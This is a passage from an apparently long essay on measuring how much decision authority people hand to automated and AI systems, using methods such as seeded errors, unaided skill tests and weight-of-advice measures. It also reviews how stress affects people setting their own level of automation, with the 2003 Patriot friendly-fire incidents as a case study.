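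If the manager would now hold the opposite view of fairness had the chatbot leaned the other way, then it had real authority over what she came to believe, whether or not either self approves. How her standards changed can help to show whether that was a loss. Elga treats standards as beliefs about the proper ways to reason, and people have such beliefs about changing their minds too. If she has always thought that she should revise her views when she hears good reasons, and she can say which reasons persuaded her, then both selves can call the change learning. If she drifted into agreement because arguing was tiresome, both can object. Her present self then has a reason for doubt like the pilot's, because she came to her new standards in a way that she herself thinks is bad.

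The case is hardest when the chatbot has also changed the manager's idea of a good reason. Her past and present selves then disagree about both what is fair and whether she was persuaded properly, and each can defend her answer only by standards that the other rejects. Notes from two years ago could prove that she has changed, but she would have to use her present standards to decide whether the change was for the worse.

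## How can the amount handed over be measured?

Researchers can measure how far the chatbot's advice changes the manager's decisions, even if nobody can say whether her new idea of fairness is better than her old one. The easiest measure is how often she accepts the advice, but researchers can learn very little from it. A radiologist who signs 97 of every 100 drafts unchanged could be carefully checking the drafts of a good program or never looking at the scans.

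*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Twenty of the experiments also asked for opinions, such as ratings of trust or confidence, but people can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

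A person who delegates can give up formal authority, real authority, the ability to decide unaided, or awareness of who is deciding. A hospital can find out who has formal authority by reading its own rules and the program's settings. It needs tests for the other three, and no single test covers them all.

### Answers before and after advice

One method is to record the radiologist's own answer, show her the program's, and then record her final answer. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far she moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

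weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor measures a growth at 10 mm, a program gives 14 mm and she settles on 13 mm, the weight she gave the program's advice is 0.75, because she moved 3 of the 4 mm towards it. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The best weight depends on how accurate she and the program are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, she does best on average with 0.5. The measure is unreliable when her first answer is close to the program's. If she starts at 10 mm, the program gives 10.5 mm and she settles on 11 mm, the weight is 2.

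For choices such as "suspicious" or "clear", Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

- The correction rate: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- The holding rate: of the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

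(Their own names are "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".) In the table, two radiologists read the same 200 scans and give the same first answers.

| First answers | Scans | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the program are both right | 130 | Keeps all 130 | Keeps all 130 |
| She and the program are both wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 | Keeps all 10 |
| She is wrong, the program is right | 40 | Corrects 28 (70%) | Corrects 20 (50%) |
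| She is right, the program is wrong | 20 | Holds 18 (90%) | Holds 10 (50%) |
| **Final reports that match the program** | 200 | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |
| **Final reports that are correct** | 200 | 176 (88%) | 160 (80%) |

A and B both accept the program's answer 170 times, and both switch to it in 30 of the 60 cases where they disagree with it. But A mostly switches when the program is right, while B's choices about when to switch are no better than chance. The program alone would get 170 answers right, and A gets more than that while B gets fewer.

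Like Guo and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the system agree from the start. Other researchers include them, which can greatly change the results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of classifying the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The traditional view counts every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, so A overrelies in 12 of the 30 cases where the program is wrong, or 40 per cent. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, she overrelies in 2 of the remaining 20, or 10 per cent. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, so readers can't safely compare their overreliance rates.

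The two rates are also misleading if read separately. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations, the participants' correction rate was 29.6 per cent and their holding rate was 71.9 per cent, which means they gave up right answers 28.1 per cent of the time. They therefore switched almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, and the holding rate was high mainly because they seldom switched. The researchers nevertheless took the high holding rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched 38.9 per cent of the time when it was right and 30.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they distinguished right advice from wrong a little better.

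Recording both answers measures real authority where the person and the system disagree. The main drawback for the radiologist is the extra time, because she has to read the scan in full before she sees the draft. If she normally opens the draft first, the result is also misleading, because it shows how she treats advice after a full reading that she may rarely do otherwise. She may defend her answer more stubbornly than usual once she has committed to it, or she may give a careless first answer because she knows that help is coming.

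Useful cases are also rare when the program is good. A program that is 98 per cent accurate makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans. If the radiologist's first answer is right on half of those, her holding rate is calculated from ten cases.

### Seeded errors

A hospital can get more of these cases by adding *seeded errors*, known wrong outputs placed among ordinary ones to see whether the person catches them. Airports do something similar with *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and the security screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system then reveals whether the threat was projected and records a hit or a miss. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from TSA, the US airport security agency, describes this as part of screeners' daily work. In the European Union, screeners who score below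 a set hit rate have to take extra training.

A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of how often a person catches errors. Suppose a hospital seeds 20 drafts that say "clear" although the scan shows a tumour, and the radiologist catches three. She caught 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. If her true rate were 3 per cent, she would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of catching three or more, and if it were 38 per cent, she would have about the same chance of catching three or fewer.

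| Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |

Twenty seeded errors can still be enough for some decisions. By the earlier figures, checking a program that is 95 per cent accurate was worthwhile only if the radiologist caught at least 39 per cent of its errors. The whole interval for three out of 20 falls just below that threshold, so this result is fairly good evidence that her checking is not worthwhile, provided the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. But 20 are too few to detect a moderate decline. If she caught ten last year and six this year, the difference could easily be chance.

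Comparing individuals takes more data. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took 93 to 189 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9, preferable when a score affects someone's job, took 357 to 728, and in the last half-year no screener saw enough. The number needed rose because most screeners came to score so highly that their scores differed little. They may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored images.

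Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. But the hit rate in covert tests was 79 per cent, lower than for projected threats, so the scores were better at ranking screeners than at predicting how many real threats they would find.

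One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that about a third showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 other screeners and found that threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot, but the effect was small. It estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

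A hospital could make its seeded errors realistic by reusing drafts in which the program made real errors that surgeons or laboratories later corrected. Similarly, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large library of threats representative of what screeners need to find, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. But a library of corrected errors contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it will tend to leave out the ones that are hardest to spot.

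The catch rate measures real authority when it matters most, which is when the system is wrong. It doesn't show why someone missed an error. A radiologist who catches 15 per cent of the errors may read 15 per cent of the scans perfectly, or read all of them badly. The rate also doesn't measure how often she makes a correct draft wrong, since someone who rejected every draft would catch every seeded error. The hospital therefore has to track what she does with correct drafts as well, using scans whose outcome it already knows.

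Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People are worse at spotting things that seldom occur, and airports project threats partly to make them less rare and so keep screeners alert. If a hospital adds 20 seeded errors to 1,000 drafts from a program that is right 98 per cent of the time, the program seems to make twice as many mistakes, and a sensible radiologist will check it more. A one-month trial would then overstate how careful she is in other months. Airports avoid this problem by projecting threats all the time, so that screeners' behaviour under testing is their ordinary behaviour. But some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates, which gives screeners a reason to learn what projected images look like.

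The main practical problem is safety. A single seeded "clear" that reached a patient could do more harm than the test does good, so the hospital's software has to intercept each seeded report as soon as the radiologist signs it and show her the correct one.

### Tests without the system

To measure how well a radiologist decides without the program, a hospital has to switch it off and test her on scans with known outcomes. If it tested her the same way before introducing the program, the difference between her two scores is an estimate of how much skill she has gained or lost.

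One person's results will rarely show whether she has got worse. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly before adopting an automated system and 72 of 100 a year later. Her score has fallen by 8 points, but the confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 20. If ten radiologists each read 100 scans and their average falls by the same amount, the interval is a loss of roughly 4 to 12 points, so the group has probably got worse, though nobody can say which members have.

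The two sets of scans must also be equally difficult. The hospital can't reuse the same set, because the radiologists may remember it. Instead, it can give half of the radiologists set X first and set Y a year later, and the other half the reverse. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out in the average.

Radiologists will probably concentrate harder on such a test than on a normal afternoon, so a good score doesn't prove that they check drafts properly in routine work. A poor score can also mislead if someone who hasn't worked alone for a year needs a few days to readjust. Repeating the test after a week of unaided work would help to distinguish rustiness from a deeper loss of skill.

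The hardest part is getting a baseline. Once everyone uses a system, it is too late to test them before they start, and new staff may never have worked without it. METR's second trial had a related problem because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Colleagues who still work unaided are an imperfect substitute for a baseline, because people who avoid a system may differ from those who use it. A hospital can also check its old signed reports against what later happened to the patients, but its mix of patients may have changed since, as it may have in the Polish colonoscopy study.

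### Estimating the work a person would have done

All of these tests are easier to use on scans than on conversations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people working with a chatbot often don't accept or reject its advice at a single moment. They may agree with its argument but not its recommendation, or keep one sentence out of ten. The paper suggests measuring how much a text changes between the user's own draft and the final version, or how the chatbot's influence grows from one message to the next. But the amount of changed text doesn't always reflect the amount of influence. For example, a chatbot's advice may be the only reason someone decides not to send a letter, even if none of the letter's text came from the chatbot.

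Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its results. A person would be overrelying on a chatbot if they relied on it and didn't get the outcome they wanted. This lets researchers study tasks that have no answer key, but they can mistake bad luck for bad judgement. For example, a person who follows excellent advice about a job interview may still not get the job.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much of the work a person handed over. They record the person's screen, keystrokes and mouse clicks, and use an AI model to turn the recording into a list of *n* steps. For each step that involved AI, the model then writes out the steps an average user would have taken without it. If the whole task would have taken *m* steps without AI, the score is

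(*m* − *n*)/*m*

Suppose a programmer takes 150 steps, 20 of them with AI, and those 20 would have taken 120 steps by hand. Then *m* is 130 + 120, or 250, and the score is (250 − 150)/250, or 0.4, which means she has handed over about two-fifths of the work.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers expected people to rely on AI more when short of time, and the average score was higher with one hour (0.45) than with four (0.31). Developers with one hour also kept a larger share of the AI-written code (15 per cent, compared with 5), but the share varied so much between people that the difference could have been due to chance. The two groups also differed slightly in how mentally demanding they said the work was, but this too could have been due to chance.

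The score measures work rather than authority, so a hundred routine steps count a hundred times as much as the one choice that determines everything else. A program that types the patient's details and measurements into a radiologist's report saves many steps without making any decisions, but if it writes the single word "clear", that may decide the outcome. Padmakumar and colleagues also recorded how developers used the AI's output, which comes closer to showing who decided. Developers with one hour reused the output directly in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with 12 per cent for those with four hours.

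The score also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. People rated more than 85 per cent of a sample of the imagined steps as plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the steps are those of an average user. An expert might have needed half as many, and a beginner might never have finished. The comparison hardly makes sense for work that nobody would have done by hand, such as searching a hospital's entire archive overnight.

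A high score also doesn't show that someone has delegated too much. After the task, developers answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Developers with higher delegation scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance among 40 people. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the roughly 30 per cent of developers who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their code well. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern will always strengthen it, so the larger figure is weak evidence. Some of the excluded developers said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and they may have learned from it. Recording people's screens continuously is also a serious intrusion, and many employees would reasonably object.

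### Changing the evidence to see who decides

The most direct test of real authority would be to change the radiologist's judgement and see whether the report changed. A hospital can't do that, but it can change the scan she sees while leaving the draft alone, and change the draft while leaving the scan alone. Suppose it prepares 200 test cases, 50 of each kind, and gets these results:

| The scan shows | The draft says | Reports signed as "suspicious" |
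|---|---|---|
| No tumour | "Clear" | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| An obvious tumour | "Clear" | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| No tumour | "Suspicious" | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| An obvious tumour | "Suspicious" | 49 of 50 (98%) |

When the draft says "clear", adding a tumour to the scan raises the share of "suspicious" reports by 20 points. When the scan shows no tumour, changing the draft from "clear" to "suspicious" raises that share by 70 points. The report the radiologist signs therefore depends much more on the draft than on the scan. If she can find nearly all of these tumours with the program switched off, she still has the ability to decide and has given up real authority. Otherwise, the test mostly shows that she lacks the ability.

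The two effects don't have to add up to 100. A very cautious radiologist might report "suspicious" whenever she suspects a tumour or the program flags one. If a healthy scan came with a "clear" draft, adding a tumour to the scan would then always change her report, and so would changing the draft to "suspicious". A hospital should therefore report both effects, because real authority isn't a fixed quantity that a person and a program divide between them.

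Seeded misses, the cases with an obvious tumour and a "clear" draft, make up one quarter of this design. The other three quarters make the test more expensive, but they allow it to work where nobody knows the right answer. A bank could give two groups of officers the same loan applications with different computer scores attached, and measure how closely approvals follow the scores. Researchers could show managers the same complaint with a chatbot's advice leaning one way or the other, and compare their verdicts. Neither test requires anyone to decide which loans are good or which verdict is fair.

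The test can miss control that people exercise in advance. A department head who carefully chose the program's alarm threshold has influenced every report, even if he never changes one. A radiologist may deliberately let the program decide minor cases, which is the forbearance that Aghion and Tirole described, so the test should include some cases that she would consider important. If the program chooses which image slices she sees first, some of the tumours should lie on other slices, or the test will miss the influence of that choice.

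The test also involves more deception than the others, because the hospital gives staff false drafts of both kinds. The hospital could ask staff for general consent beforehand without revealing which cases are tests, but people who expect tests will look more carefully, so the result would probably overstate the radiologist's authority on an ordinary day.

### A set of measures for one clinic

A clinic doesn't need all of these methods. Suppose it has ten radiologists who each read 40 scans a day, 230 days a year, and a full reading takes four minutes. The following measures would take each radiologist about 22 hours a year, a little over 1 per cent of their working time.

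| Measure | How often | What it measures | Hours a year for each radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the rules and the program's settings | After every update | Formal authority | 0 |
| Hide the draft until she records her own reading | 1 scan in 50, at random | Real authority where she and the program disagree | 12 |
| Seed a wrong draft and tell her afterwards | 1 scan in 200 | Real authority where the program is wrong | 3 |
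| Test her on 100 scans without the program | Before adoption, then yearly | Ability to decide unaided | 7 |
| Ask her to predict her results before she sees them | Yearly | Awareness of who is deciding | Minutes |

The unaided test has to come first because it is the only one that loses its baseline if the clinic starts it later. The predictions take almost no effort to collect and are the only direct measure of awareness here. If a radiologist thinks she caught 40 of her 46 seeded errors but caught 20, she is wrong about how closely she checks, regardless of how closely she should.

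In the first year, the clinic should judge the team rather than its members, because the team's catch rate can be estimated more precisely. If a radiologist catches 23 of 46 seeded errors, the confidence interval for that rate is about 35 to 65 per cent. If a team catches 230 of 460, the interval is about 45 to 55 per cent.

The measures are more useful together than separately. If the team catches fewer seeded errors but still reads scans as well without the program, its members have probably stopped looking closely. If both results get worse, they have probably lost skill. If neither result changes but the team signs more drafts unaltered, the program has probably improved, and the extra acceptance is justified.

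A software team could do much the same by planting known bugs in copies of code written by an AI agent and having each programmer occasionally do a small task alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices and that few followed people over time. A team that kept such records for several years would therefore also collect data that researchers lack.

The manager who consults a chatbot about fairness can do a simpler version herself. For one case in ten, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die, she writes down her verdict before she opens the chatbot, and later compares it with her final decision. If she changes her mind in half of these cases, and nearly always towards leniency, she will know how much the chatbot influences her and in which direction, though not which verdict was fairer.

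## Are people well placed to set their own level of control under stress?

With adaptable automation, the user sets the level of automation during the work, often under stress. An operator with an alarm sounding has to decide on the spot how much to leave to the machine, without the time a manager has to roll a die and write down her verdict before she opens a chatbot. Stress covers several different conditions, which don't all affect people in the same way.

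### Different kinds of stress

Time pressure limits how much a person can take in. People in a hurry tend to skip information they consider less important, and they may stick to a familiar method even if another would work better. A high workload divides attention between tasks that the person could manage separately. Noise distracts people and takes effort to ignore. Fatigue makes attention lapse. Surprise forces people to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do.

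Social threat, such as performing in front of judges, raises the stress hormone cortisol. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, review evidence that stress impairs the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that people use to direct attention and combine information. In one experiment they cite, people who took a drug form of cortisol did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Other research they cite suggests that stress makes it harder to learn from feedback, which people must do to notice that a system is less reliable than they thought.

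Experiments often mix stress with lack of time. As McGuire and Bernkopf point out, people with a time limit may rely on a system more because they feel stressed, or because they have no time to do anything else.

A person under stress has to judge both the task and her own state. Suppose stress lowers the radiologist's chance of catching a program's error from 0.5 to 0.2, and unusual scans on an emergency night lower the program's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent. As in the earlier examples, a wrong report counts as a loss of 100, a check counts as a loss of 1, and she spoils one correct draft in a hundred.

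| Situation | Program's accuracy | Her chance of catching an error | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, ordinary scans | 95% | 0.5 | +0.55 |
| Stressed, ordinary scans | 95% | 0.2 | −0.95 |
| Calm, unusual scans | 80% | 0.5 | +8.20 |
| Stressed, unusual scans | 80% | 0.2 | +2.20 |

If she realises that she is stressed but not that the scans are unusual, she will sign drafts that she should check. But if stress makes her reject one correct draft in 20, checking the unusual scans loses 1 instead of gaining 2.2. She needs to notice all of these changes, and stress may impair the attention this requires.

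### Choosing a level in noise

In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (2011), Sauer, Kao and colleagues trained 60 people for four hours on a highly automated simulation of an industrial process, then tested them for four hours in noise and in quiet. One group could choose the level of automation freely, another received prompts to choose, and a third had to choose.

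Participants chose higher levels of automation when there was noise, which partly explains why the noise did little harm to their work. Forcing people to choose a level had a marginal advantage, perhaps because people absorbed in a task forget that they can change it. But all three groups set their own level, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better if someone or something else had set it.

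The same research group made that comparison in a later experiment with 36 people, again in noise and in quiet. One group set the level themselves, while the system changed it for a second group in response to events and for a third in response to their performance. No group clearly performed better than the others, but with only about a dozen people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

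People who set their own level of control managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Their confidence doesn't prove that they chose well, but staying active could make it easier to take over after a failure. People whose level the system set based on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups, so letting a system choose doesn't always make the work less stressful.

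### The effort of choosing

Choosing a level of control is an extra task that competes with the work for attention. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this effect in two experiments, each with 36 students in the final analysis. The students kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managed fuel levels, and watched for faults that an automatic monitor had missed. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

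In the first experiment, the system switched this task according to an index of the student's engagement, based on brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The switching was meant to keep engagement steady. In the second experiment, students pressed a key whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic control. In both experiments, each student who controlled the switching had a partner who received the same switches at the same times but had no influence over them.

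| Average result | Brain signals switch | Partner without control | Student chooses | Partner without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Missed faults that the student caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Students who chose when to automate managed the fuel worse than their partners and found the work more demanding. Both members of a pair had the same amount of automatic control at the same times, so the most likely reason is the effort of watching their own performance and deciding when to press the key. In the first experiment, none of the differences between students and partners in the table was statistically significant. When Bailey and colleagues compared students who chose when to switch with those whose switching was triggered by their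 brain signals, the only significant difference was that choosing felt like more work.

This design made choosing unusually hard work, since a student who wanted a minute of help had to ask for it six times. The students also had only 20 minutes of practice, much less than the participants in the noise experiments. Most of those who could choose used automatic control about 7 per cent of the time, although a few used it up to 40 per cent of the time.

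Students who switched more often had larger joystick errors. Bailey and colleagues suggest that choosing distracted them, but the errors could also have caused the switching. Students were told to press the key when their performance seemed to be slipping, so those who were bad at the joystick task had more reason to press it.

Students in another experiment also took more help when they had more to do. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, had 36 students distinguish short lines and tones from slightly longer ones, using an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. When the students had to judge lines and tones together, they spent 41 per cent of the time at the highest level of help they could choose, compared with 30 per cent when they judged only one kind. Everyone did the combined task last, however, so some of the increase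 may have come from experience with the aid.

The students would have done better with even more help on the lines. A score called *d′* measures how well someone separates targets from non-targets. It is 0 for guessing and rises with accuracy. An aid that is right on 90 per cent of both targets and non-targets scores about 2.56. In the combined task, their final answers about the lines scored only 1.25, even with the aid's help. At the highest level, the aid's answer counted unless the student vetoed it, so a student who picked that level and never intervened would have scored about twice as high.

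Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to a fixed level, and these students generally did better than those who could choose. This may be partly because everyone in the fixed group had some help from the aid throughout, while those who could choose sometimes worked without it. The two groups were also in separate experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that having a choice made people do worse. It does fit the researchers' warning that the amount of control people want may differ from the amount they need.

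### Does stress make people follow a system more?

Time pressure usually makes people rely more on automation. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes related work by Rice and Keller. When people had plenty of time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. A later experiment suggested that time pressure helps in this way only if the target is hard to find, which makes sense because people don't need much help to find an easy one.

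In these experiments, a time limit could improve results without improving people's judgement of the aid. People in a hurry overruled the aid less often, which improved results only if the aid was reliable enough. Somebody who works well with a system under pressure may therefore wrongly conclude that she judges it well, and follow a worse system just as readily.

Using a system more doesn't always mean thinking less. Boussemart (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning simulated military strikes used the automation more often under time pressure but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, a time limit made people worse at correcting wrong answers but didn't clearly make them follow the chatbot more.

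McGuire and Bernkopf tested stress without a time limit. Their 80 participants, nearly all serving members of the military, took either the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges, or a harmless version of it. The real test raised both cortisol and anxiety. Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. They gave an answer, saw the answer of one of two AI aids, and made a final choice. The researchers told them both aids were about 90 per cent reliable, but one was right only 60 per cent of the time. Everyone earned $0.40 for each correct answer, but only half of them knew this during the task.

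Overall, stress didn't significantly change how often participants switched to an aid's answer when they disagreed with it. Among the 63 men, the effect depended on whether they knew about the payment. Stress lowered reliance on the good aid among men who didn't know, and seems to have made their reliance less sensitive to how good the aid was. Stressed men in that group followed the good aid only 10 percentage points more often than the poor one, compared with 27 points among stressed men who knew.

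This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from small groups of men and the statistical result was borderline. There were too few women to compare. If the result is real, it suggests that people under stress can still tell a good system from a bad one when they have a reason to try. That is mildly encouraging for emergencies, where people usually have a very strong reason to try.

McGuire and Bernkopf note that participants followed the poor aid 51 to 60 per cent of the time, close to its actual reliability of 60 per cent. But matching reliance to reliability is not the best policy. Participants disagreed with the aids in 56 per cent of trials, which implies that their own first answers were right about half the time if their errors and the aids' errors were independent and evenly spread. On that assumption, when participants and the poor aid disagreed, the aid was right about 50 per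 cent of the time and the participants about 33 per cent. Participants should therefore have followed even the poor aid whenever they disagreed with it, unless they could tell which of their own answers were right. They probably relied on both aids too little, with or without stress.

Stressed participants also said they trusted both aids more, although they didn't follow them more overall. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of research on AI advice in risky settings, similarly concludes that when people report less trust in a system, they don't consistently rely on it less. Asking people during an emergency how much they trust a system would therefore be a poor way to find out how much they are leaving to it.

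### The Patriot firings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode is the change from step 5 to step 6 on the earlier ten-step scale. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

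The Army had made a habit of using automatic mode long before the war. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, gives the history in *Patriot Wars*. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control every step of the response, so units used the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The mode's apparent success there encouraged the Army to trust it.

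Hawley observed in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the Patriot operator's role changed "by degrees" from controlling the system to supervising it, while training and procedures failed to keep up. An Army briefing also acknowledged that some of the skills operators needed to follow aircraft had atrophied during 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

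The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) estimates that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

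In that minute, the battery's crew could see the symbol on the radar and knew that the Tornado had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. Neither crew knew that the Tornado's identification equipment was faulty. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only an indirect link to headquarters and a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

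If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile but doesn't specify the firing mode. It calls them fully trained, though not in recognising false alarms, while the trade publication FlightGlobal calls them newly trained. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence.

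After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

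The tactical director had changed the level of automation without meaning to. He either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in, and his order turned a system that couldn't fire into one that would fire unless someone stopped it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

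Even a calm officer would have struggled to know how far to trust a warning. Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, of which Patriot units shot down about one in 20,000. Mistakes made up a large share of the engagements because missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights. A crew that knew only how rarely the system mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted its warnings too much.

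Refusing to trust Patriot would also have been dangerous. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get such permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately there were no more missiles for it to stop.

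Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he had some stake in concluding that it was to blame. But the Defense Science Board also found that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war, and it recommended giving operators more control. Neither account includes a measure of how stressed anyone was. The Tornado's loss may have been due more to missing information than to panic, since a relaxed crew would have seen the same screen and had the same minute to respond. Stress more plausibly contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, where the tactical director may have forgotten something he knew.

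### Can noise stand in for danger?

People in a laboratory know that the noise is harmless and will stop. They have practised on the same simulation, and nobody dies if they choose the wrong level. Fear could make people hand over more than they would in noise, or take control from a system that is working well. We can't tell from the noise experiments which would happen.

Noise also doesn't make the automation less reliable, so taking more help when a loud room makes it harder to concentrate is usually sensible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a harder choice, because the lack of codes and communications limited their own judgement and also made the system's classification less trustworthy. Someone who has learned to hand over more whenever work becomes difficult will do so at the wrong time if the same emergency has made the system less reliable.

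The social stress test is closer to danger in that it produces a measurable hormonal response. But McGuire and Bernkopf's participants finished the speech before they started the number task, and the speech had nothing to do with the aids. The experiment is therefore better evidence about someone still shaken after a bad meeting than about a pilot whose engine has just failed.

The noise experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about tiring or unpleasant workplaces where the automation keeps working normally, but weak evidence about emergencies. Researchers could learn more by giving experienced crews an unexpected failure in a realistic simulator and letting them set the level of automation. Comparable crews could face the same failure at each fixed level, to show which works best. The failure should leave the automation intact in half of the scenarios and corrupt the data it uses in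 the other half. Crews who can judge well under stress should take more help when the automation is intact and less when its data is corrupted.

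## Who should set the level of control when the person cannot judge it well?

A crew that can't tell whether the automation still has good data can't sensibly decide how much control to give it, but someone or something must. The crew can choose anyway, the automation can choose, the crew can follow a limit they accepted before the flight, or an institution such as an airline or a parliament can impose one.

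### The person, at the time

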